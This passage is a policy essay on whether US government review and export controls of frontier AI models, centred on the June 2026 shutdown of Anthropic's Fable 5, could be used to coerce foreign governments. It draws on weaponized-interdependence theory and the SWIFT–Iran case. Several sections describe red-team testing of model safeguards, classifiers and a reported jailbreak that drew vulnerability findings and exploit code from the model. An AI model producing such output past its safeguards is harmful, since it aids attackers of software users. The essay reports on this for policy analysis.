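# Could government safety review of frontier AI models become a tool of economic coercion?

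## What government review of frontier models is, and what would make it coercion

In a predeployment review, a government examines an AI model before the developer releases it. Governments review frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Officials want to see these models early because the skill that lets a model repair software also lets it break into software, and a hostile user could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed.

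In the United States, this testing began as an arrangement between a standards agency and a few companies. President Donald Trump made it national policy on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two models it had released that week. Anthropic ended up turning the models off for everyone.

American companies lead in frontier AI, so a US official who decides who may use a model also decides whether banks, hospitals and ministries abroad may use it. In principle, that official could hold a model back on safety grounds and then ask a foreign government for a tariff cut or an arms purchase before approving it. This would be economic coercion, which means threatening or imposing an economic loss to make another government change an unrelated policy.

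### What reviewers do

Reviewers measure what a model can do, for instance by having it search real programs for security flaws, and they attack its safeguards. Developers build those safeguards in layers, training the model to decline dangerous requests and running classifiers alongside it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests and answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the safeguards. It is called narrow if it unlocks one specific behaviour and universal if it unlocks a class of them.

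This work takes a long time and never shows that a model's safeguards are unbreakable. Before releasing its model Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Even so, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no developer can probably make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks at present.

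If every frontier model has some jailbreak, an official who wants to restrict a model will always find a reason. Preventing arbitrary restrictions then requires a threshold, a stated level of jailbreak severity below which the government leaves a model alone. According to Anthropic, neither companies nor governments had agreed on such a threshold when the first case arose.

Before 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service told legislators in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting on the tests.

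### Executive Order 14409

The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is largely about defending government and private computer systems against attack. Its third section covers the review of frontier models.

The review starts with a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles codebreaking and signals intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build it. The process also sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

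Only cyber skill counts towards designation, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to design a pathogen would not be designated. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of giving systems human values, towards AI security. "Safety review" is therefore a common but imprecise name for the American process.

A developer that takes part then gives the government access to its covered model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it as coming just before public release. A covered model may therefore go to the government, then to the trusted partners, and then to the public, and Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage can last. An unsigned draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to IAPP, a professional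 association for privacy and AI governance.

A trusted partner is a company, agency or country with early or continued access to a restricted model. Under the order, the developer and the government select these partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Trump also named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the order as operators that should get help. No provision deals with foreign governments or companies, so they are neither barred from being partners nor entitled to be. Officials could use the choice of partners to favour one country over another, which makes it the first place to look for pressure on other countries.

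The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Just Security, a journal of law and national security, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement by such an order anyway, because he would have needed an existing statute, which he did not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

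However, the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves each department's existing legal authority. One such authority is export control, the Commerce Department's power to require a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. Commerce did not need the order when it acted against Anthropic.

The government therefore had two separate instruments from the start: a voluntary review, which lets officials learn about a model before its release, and compulsory export controls, which let them stop the model at any time. A developer who declines the review is still subject to the export controls.

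### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the company had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. Anthropic had also unsettled officials in April by announcing Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability.

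On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much heavier safeguards and went to the public.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next as close to an accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about another matter. At their suggestion, he repeated it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models were a concern, including those of other companies' models. On 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or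 take the models off the market.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. It was an is-informed letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one named company at once, without the usual draft rule and public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Failure to comply could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

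Lutnick's stated reason for the restriction was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but the restriction applied equally to Canada and Japan. The letter gave no details of the jailbreak. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought the determination had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on a rule about specific hostile countries. Lawyers also dispute whether export law covers remote use of a model at all.

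The order banned only foreigners, but Anthropic turned off both models for all customers, for two practical reasons. First, US export law has a "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because giving access to a French engineer in San Francisco, or to Anthropic's own French staff, counted as exporting to France. Second, the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

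The programmer Simon Willison had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute that evening and logged the first failure at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026). Accounts of the deadline differ. Herrera and Nolan say Commerce set a 90-minute limit and then imposed the controls, while *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter itself.

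The two sides also disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the government's version. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that made the model work as a cyber weapon. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic had refused because it put a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

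Anthropic later went through the Amazon report with the government and tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, down to its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that result, but the claim is specific, and outsiders with access to the same models could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company within two days of the shutdown. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. Sacks's conflicting description came with much less technical detail, so the jailbreak was probably minor.

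That does not settle the motive. Officials who had heard of an alarming report only the day before might overreact in good faith. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that, given the earlier quarrel, outsiders could hardly tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked.

### How access came back

Lutnick relented in two stages. A letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organisations listed in its Annex A, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. In the passages quoted by Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick said he had considered the risk of diversion and judged the safeguards appropriate. Reddie (2026) noted that the permission also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic.

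Mythos 5 came back first, even though it was the version with fewer safeguards. Commerce must therefore have been judging users as well as models, and been ready to accept a more dangerous tool if it trusted the people using it. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations and said that it was still working with the government to widen access to its other domestic and international partners.

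On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners, as before the shutdown.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own technical staff thought highly of the old safeguards that had led to the ban.

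Anthropic had also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to work beside the evaluators. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. In the letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively among his reasons for lifting the restrictions. He was vaguer in public, writing on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that could cover a security patch or almost anything else (Fortune, 2026).

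### From a single letter to a standing practice

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June.

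OpenAI described the government's role differently in public and to its employees. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that it sent a list. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The memo is the better evidence of what happened, since Altman was telling staff how the launch would work and had no need to be diplomatic. OpenAI also wrote in its public post that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners around the world.

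The restriction was short. The administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only because its steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does, and that OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

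More evidence for that reading came in mid-July. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their strongest models themselves, through Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies would get access. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

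The denial and the report can both be true, because deciding who gets a model early is different from approving its general release, and the official denied only the second. The difference may matter little to a foreign bank or ministry, which will need a place on the list of partners if the limited stage lasts for months.

The framework Trump had ordered was due by 1 August. Early that month, an official said it was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. It was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition from the left and right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while the White House had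 largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

*オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, reports that open-weight models fall outside the framework's review. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Fable 5 could become unavailable in an evening because every query went through machines that Anthropic controlled. A letter could not have that effect on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

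Autumn releases followed the pattern set in June. On 1 September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic, at least, now seems to normally release a strong public model alongside a stronger restricted one, so lists of approved users seem likely to last even when there is no emergency.

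On 13 October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are one critic's view.) By mid-October the June controls were gone and the review was running under rules the public had not seen. Commerce has lifted the licence requirement but has not given up its claim that it may impose another.

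### Safety, leverage, exchange and coercion

Arguments about these events often run together four things that need different evidence.

A restriction is a safety restriction if officials impose it because they expect harm and would lift it once they had dealt with that harm. The limit on GPT-5.6 fits this description if the official account is right. In that account, the White House wanted time to test the model, took less than two weeks and then stood aside. A mistaken or clumsy restriction can still be a safety restriction, and the ban on Fable 5 may have been both mistaken and clumsy.

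Leverage is the ability to harm someone by withholding what they need, whether or not anyone means to use it. A government has leverage when it controls a chokepoint, a point in a network that others must pass through and that one state can close. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the use of chokepoints to spy on others or cut them off. Any effective restriction on a widely used frontier model gives Washington some leverage over foreign users, even if every official involved cares only about stopping hackers. Evidence that the June shutdown hurt allies is therefore evidence of leverage, but not by itself of coercion.

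Governments also bargain openly by making agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another, a common diplomatic practice called issue linkage. The United States might offer an ally early access to a restricted model if the ally shares its own test results or even opens a market to American goods. Wise or not, such a deal is an exchange rather than coercion, provided that the ally can refuse and be no worse off than before.

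Coercion begins when the stronger side penalizes refusal, either by threatening to take something away or by taking it away and demanding something for its return. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat therefore depends on the baseline, meaning what the other side had or could reasonably expect. If an American negotiator in May 2026 had proposed early access to Fable 5 in return for a lower tariff, it would have been an offer, because no foreigner had the model yet. The same proposal on 20 June would have been a threat, because foreign customers had been using Fable 5 until the government ordered them cut off.

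New models make the baseline harder to define. If Washington gives a restricted model to ten allies and withholds it from an eleventh, the eleventh keeps everything it had. But its banks now face attackers and competitors with better tools, and it had reason to expect the same treatment as the others. Reasonable people will disagree about whether it has suffered a loss or missed out on a benefit. Where an ally has long had the same access as its peers, the expectation is strong enough that excluding it looks like a penalty.

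### A test with three parts

Calling a restriction coercive requires showing that an identifiable demand exists, that it is unrelated to the model's risk, and that access depends on meeting it.

The demand must be for something another government could do or refuse to do, such as repealing a tax, buying aircraft, or changing its vote in an international body. General hostility is not enough, nor is an ally's suspicion that a concession would please Washington. A letter, the text of an agreement, or a public statement by an official with authority over access would be good evidence of a demand.

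A demand is related to the risk if meeting it would make harm from the model less likely or less severe. Better security at the data centres that run the model, background checks on users and a promise to report jailbreaks would all qualify, while a lower tariff on American cars would not. Some demands are harder to classify, such as a demand that the ally use the model only on American cloud services. American officials might sincerely want the model on machines they can monitor, but American cloud companies would also make money. If the ally proposes an equally secure arrangement and officials reject it without a security reason, that is a sign that they wanted the business for American companies.

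Dependence is usually the hardest part to establish, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a country that signs a trade deal in March and receives a model in April may have got the model for unrelated reasons. The evidence is stronger if two countries with similar security get different treatment and only one has made the concession, or if access stops when talks fail and resumes when they succeed.

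The test deliberately leaves out motive. Officials have mixed motives and seldom write them down, so outsiders can argue about them endlessly, as the dispute over Fable 5 shows. A sincere concern about safety also wouldn't excuse the conduct. A minister who truly fears a model's hacking ability but offers to overlook it in return for a trade concession has still coerced the other side.

The June shutdown meets two of the three conditions. The government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and more commitments followed. Access depended on the result, since Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments as grounds for lifting the controls. But Anthropic's known commitments concern risk: a better classifier, earlier testing and faster warnings. The commitment least related to the original jailbreak was computing power for government research, and even that was for work on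 AI security. The government was also pressuring an American company, whereas economic coercion targets another government. On the public record, the government forced a domestic firm into a safety agreement, and the harm to foreign users was a side effect.

The test still has two weaknesses. Because it requires an identifiable demand, it will miss pressure that nobody puts into words. A government that watched Fable 5 disappear might drop a planned tax on American technology companies without any official asking it to, and Washington would have gained a concession without coercion as defined here. The test will also be hard to apply when access to models is one item in a long agreement that also covers tariffs, energy and defence. The demand is then on paper and clearly unrelated to the model's risk, but it may be impossible to tell which promise was given in exchange for which benefit.

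## The case that review will be used to pressure other countries

People who expect Washington to use model review against other countries argue that the United States controls a technology those countries increasingly rely on, that its officials can withhold it within hours, and that states with this kind of control have exploited it before. They seldom claim to know what any official intends. Farrell and Newman (2019) developed the theory behind this argument from banking and the internet in *Weaponized Interdependence*, and later writers have applied it to AI.

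### Why hubs form and what a state can do with them

Farrell and Newman argued that the most important global networks have become very lopsided. A few points, which they call hubs, have far more connections than the rest, and most traffic passes through them. They were answering an older view, which they associate with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that global networks have several competing centres and make countries depend on each other. On that view, a state that cut others off would hurt itself, and its targets could go elsewhere.

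They give several reasons for this. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has many connections, many services become more useful as more people join, and the operator of a busy hub learns things that smaller rivals don't. Leaving eventually becomes very hard. A bank that dislikes the dominant payment network gains nothing by quitting alone, because it would have to persuade thousands of other banks to move with it.

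Companies built these hubs to save money or win markets, without any government planning them. Most ended up in rich countries, above all the United States, because those countries led in technology at the time. A state with a hub on its territory can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one guard can observe everyone. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalize them for using it, which is the chokepoint effect.

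A state can use either power only if it has jurisdiction over the hub, physical or legal, and institutions that can make the hub's operator obey. The European Union had jurisdiction but lacked the institutions. Europe hosts the main network for payment messages, but the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could use the network against others only when all its members agreed.

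### How Iran lost its banking connections

That network is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by the New York bank now called Citibank. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, which left banks much more dependent on it than they might have been on the rival system.

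Governments first wanted SWIFT for its records. An international anti-money-laundering body asked for access in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the data for years to trace terrorist money.

In January 2012, an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. In February, a US Senate committee approved a provision that would have let the government sanction SWIFT. In March, the EU, which had its own worries about the programme, banned financial messaging services from dealing with listed Iranian institutions. SWIFT disconnected those institutions, including Iran's central bank.

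The later negotiations bear most on AI. Reconnecting the banks became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement included it. Western governments had cut off access, demanded a change of policy, and restored access when they got it. They had also justified the cut-off as protection, since Iran was supposedly using the network to finance the programme they wanted to stop. The same measure therefore served as both a safeguard and a bargaining chip.

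In 2012 the United States had European help, and Farrell and Newman doubt that it could easily have acted against united European opposition. In 2018 it came close to doing so. Trump left the nuclear agreement and threatened new restrictions, and the EU objected. SWIFT, a European cooperative, nevertheless did what Washington wanted and disconnected major Iranian institutions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

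### Who controls frontier models

The United States has much stronger jurisdiction over frontier models than it had over SWIFT. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from American developers in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe. The list is hand-picked and includes many models well below the frontier, so the count probably understates the American lead at the top. The Center for American Progress describes three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as clearly ahead.

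The computing power needed to train and run such models is just as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records and production data, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

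A newcomer would have to spend enormous sums to compete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, and that even the smallest of the five American developers it tracked, SpaceXAI, was using about 600,000. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies, most of them American. The US government could therefore stop a model through an order to either the developer or the cloud company.

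Europe has few alternatives of its own. In *Get over your X*, a paper for the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, Giorgos Verdi reports that three American companies hold 70% of Europe's cloud market and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025. Verdi puts the French developer Mistral's share of the world market for language models at about 2%.

The United States also depends on other countries for AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it relies on Dutch machines to do so. But an interruption to either supply would mainly stop new data centres, because chips already installed would keep working, whereas losing access to a model takes effect the same day.

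Customers are less tied to any one developer of frontier models than banks are to SWIFT. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks use it, while a hospital that uses Claude gains very little from other hospitals using it and could switch to an OpenAI model without waiting for them. There are few leading developers because frontier models cost so much to build. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many interchangeable suppliers, such as oil, where no single state can cut off supply.

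However, switching between American suppliers does not protect a foreign customer from the American government. A French bank that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI or Google still depends on a company the Commerce Department can regulate. To avoid that, it would need a Chinese model, one of the few European ones, or an open-weight model on its own machines. The strength of the argument depends partly on how good these alternatives are.

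### Why a cut-off would be quick and easy

In Stanford HAI's count, the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an API, which lets customers send queries to a model on someone else's computers. Developers released 45 of the 95 models this way. API customers hold no copy of the model, which is why Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours in June. By comparison, SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks six weeks after the campaign group wrote to it.

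A threat to cut off a service is more useful when the cut-off can be imposed and lifted quickly. An official who can stop the service in an evening does not have to build a coalition first, and one who can restore it just as fast can offer to do so in return for a concession.

Customers can't rely on the companies to resist. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) points out that being a large customer gives a country influence over a supplier that wants its money, but much less over a government acting on security grounds. Microsoft has promised to go to court if Washington orders it to shut down cloud services in Europe, but Verdi warns Europeans not to rely on such promises. American companies have to follow American law, and Verdi expects them to be the weaker side against a determined administration. Anthropic complied with the June order the same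 evening, although it thought the order was mistaken.

The institutions have also changed since 2019, when Farrell and Newman found that the United States had few legal means of making its internet companies cut other people off. The government has since used a letter to make an AI company do this. It also now has a review process that lets officials see a model before almost anyone outside the developer.

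Early access to a model gives the government a weaker version of the panopticon effect, because reviewers study the model and nothing in the June order lets them read what foreign customers type into it. But the NSA, which decides which models the review covers, is also a spy agency. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that American agencies, including the NSA, had been testing Anthropic's Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. If a new model can find flaws in software used worldwide, whoever gets it first has some weeks to exploit or patch them before others know they exist. An ally would therefore have good reason to offer something in return for early access.

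Officials also influence who is in that queue. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the reported July change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. By September, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, but according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, people outside the administration were confused about how the programme worked. An applicant who does not know the criteria cannot show that officials applied them unfairly, and is likely to pay close attention to any hint about what would help.

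Officials could also give a country a weaker model instead of cutting off its access. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the June order points towards a system in which different countries get different versions of the same American model. Verdi had raised the possibility earlier, noting that Trump wanted to sell allies a downgraded version of the F-47 fighter because they might not always be allies. A government that can adjust a model's quality can apply pressure in small steps and describe each one as a safety precaution, which would make it hard for an ally to prove that it was being punished.

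### Heath's Chokepoint State

The legal scholar J. Benton Heath applies Farrell and Newman's idea to how the second Trump administration governs at home. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written in the days after the June order, he argues that the administration increasingly bases its power on controlling access to what people need, whether goods, money or information. Whoever controls access can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through Congress or the usual rulemaking.

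Heath compares the AI order to the Compact for Higher Education, in which the administration offered universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted wide-ranging new obligations. The compact was formally voluntary, but the government also controlled grants and visas, so a university that refused had reason to worry. The AI order similarly offers early access to "trusted partners" without saying what makes a partner trustworthy. Heath noticed that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection, and took this as a sign of a patronage relationship.

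At that point the order had no obvious penalty behind it, so Heath argued that AI companies would join out of self-interest. Developers that have bet billions of dollars on AI want protection from competitors, and a company that helps the government choose who gets new models can strengthen its own position. The shutdown ten days after the order also gave companies a reason to fear refusing, which makes the comparison with the universities closer than it was when Heath drew it.

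By "allies" Heath mostly means friendly companies and political supporters. Extending the argument to foreign governments is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since the same officials deal with both groups and the order gives them as much discretion in one case as in the other. But an American university depends on Washington for grants, student visas and much else, while France has its own army, market and courts, so a method that works on a university may fail on France. Heath also acknowledges that the order may come to nothing, as many of Trump's initiatives have.

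### Conner's argument from discretion

The president can decide who gets a model, when, and on what terms, under rules that only a small group has read. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that a president could therefore abuse this power without anyone finding out. Because the administration has a record of using federal power against its critics, Conner sees little reason to trust it.

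In Conner's examples, the White House could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It could also secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened, and concedes that the June restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

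These examples are all domestic, and the only mention of US allies is a passing remark that the secrecy will not reassure them. Yet foreign governments are in some ways easier to pressure than domestic opponents. If the White House shut out the Democrats, they could sue, hold hearings and campaign on the issue. A foreign government has no vote in American elections and little chance in an American court. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because if it made concessions to regain access, it would not want its own voters to know.

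Secret review criteria would also make pressure on other countries easier to deny. A threat works as long as the threatened government understands it, even if the public does not. If the criteria were published, an ally that met them could ask why it was still waiting. Without published criteria, an official can mention a trade dispute and a pending access request in the same meeting and later deny any connection. The discretion Conner points to could therefore make the pressure possible, and outsiders might never be able to prove it.

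### A forecast from late 2025

Verdi's paper opens with a scenario written some months before the June shutdown. In the scenario, Trump signs an order on "Regulating Access to American Technology" in November 2026. The order lets the president declare a digital security emergency and limit or shut down cloud services, AI applications and military software for foreign users. Its stated purpose is national security, but it names European digital rules and taxes as threats to American technology.

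Later in this scenario, in early 2027, the Commerce Department requires a licence for each export of advanced AI chips and exempts only countries that sign a technology security agreement. American officials tell the EU that it can have an agreement if it drops its "unfair" barriers to American digital trade. Meanwhile, chip orders for Europe's planned AI data centres are on hold. The scenario meets all three parts of the test for coercion.

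Verdi foresaw the method quite well. In 2026 the US government suddenly cut off foreign access to an AI service on national security grounds, through a Commerce Department licence requirement. Verdi also expected confusion about how far the president's powers over digital services reach, and lawyers were arguing about that within days.

The politics differed from those in Verdi's scenario. The government acted against one American company over one reported flaw, and it used existing export law rather than the new emergency power Verdi had imagined. It cited a military risk from hostile countries, not European taxes or rules, and it settled for security commitments from the company. Ballesteros and Lundblad think the reporting suggests that the restriction on foreigners was a fast legal way to force a general pause, not simply a move against Europe.

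Only the part of the scenario about capacity came true. Verdi's story is one of coercion because it includes a demand for a trade concession, and the June episode included no such demand.

### The step from can to will

The general argument is weakest on whether states will actually use this leverage. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor *can* exploit its position to gain a bargaining advantage. Showing that the condition holds for frontier models does not show that anyone will act on it. Farrell and Newman call their two cases a "plausibility probe", meaning a check that the mechanism can work as they describe. They did not count how often states with hubs use them for coercion, so the Iranian case cannot be used to estimate how likely coercion is with AI.

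In their other case, the internet, the American government by contrast largely refrained from cutting others off, though it used its position heavily for surveillance. Its control was arguably greater there than in banking, since so much of the world's data passed through American companies. In 2009 an official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance because protesters in Iran were using the service, and even this small request caused controversy. The United States also wrote exceptions into its sanctions so that technology companies could support openness in Iran.

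Farrell and Newman give several reasons for this restraint. Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama thought an open internet would spread democracy. They could hardly ask other governments not to interfere with it while using it as a weapon themselves. American companies were also earning money from foreign users, and the government lacked the legal tools to make those companies exclude anyone.

The legal obstacle is gone, at least for AI models, and the belief in openness has weakened. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes a White House that judges partners by how much they help the United States win the AI race. But the commercial reason for restraint is as strong as before. American developers want foreign customers, and every threat gives those customers a reason to look elsewhere. Farrell and Newman expected American control of global networks to erode fastest if allies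 came to see it as a danger to themselves, a risk that an official thinking a few years ahead would consider.

This administration's conduct with other technologies is better evidence of willingness. According to Verdi, American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the satellite service Starlink unless it agreed to a deal on its minerals. If so, they tied a friendly country's access to an unrelated demand. Verdi also reports that Trump used tariffs and the promise of tariff relief to push the EU to weaken its digital rules. These cases are a better guide to the likely use of AI models than the theory is, because they involve the same president and similar demands. Still, Ukraine was at war and had no substitute for Starlink, and few allies would be as desperate for an AI model.

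Other evidence suggests restraint, or at least different aims. The White House called the June bans "a last resort", according to CEPA, another think tank on transatlantic affairs. And in early 2025, President Joe Biden's AI diffusion rule limited how many advanced chips a number of countries, including some EU members, could import. By Verdi's account, the administration wanted to keep chips from leaking to China, not to punish these countries or make a deal with them, and no concession from them would have won an exemption.

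## The case that the fear is exaggerated

A government that shuts off a product its own companies sell hurts itself as well as its target. Sceptics conclude that AI models are a poor tool for coercion and that the June shutdown, which some people saw as a rehearsal for it, was a blunder. Nick Reiners (2026) makes this case most directly in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for CEPA.

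Reiners calls the shutdown a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, made with export controls, the only tool the administration had. Reiners also argues that a White House trying to coerce its allies has less self-destructive options than ordering America's most profitable companies to shut off their services. The account of the June shutdown could be right even if the claim about incentives is wrong, so each needs its own evidence.

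### A hasty order with a tool made for foreigners

The timing supports Reiners. A timeline in *Fable 6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the government's request, Anthropic's answer and the export controls all on 12 June. Officials had heard about the jailbreak only the day before, which left little time to plan a campaign against allied governments.

The choice of tool also explains why the order was directed at foreigners, as Ballesteros and Lundblad suggested, because export controls work by restricting foreign access. An official who used them only to get a dangerous product off the market would still have had to write an order against foreigners, and nobody in Paris or Tokyo could have told whether the motive was safety or coercion.

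"Only tool" is fair if it means the only way to compel a company. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and OpenAI did, although by then it had seen what happened to a company that refused.

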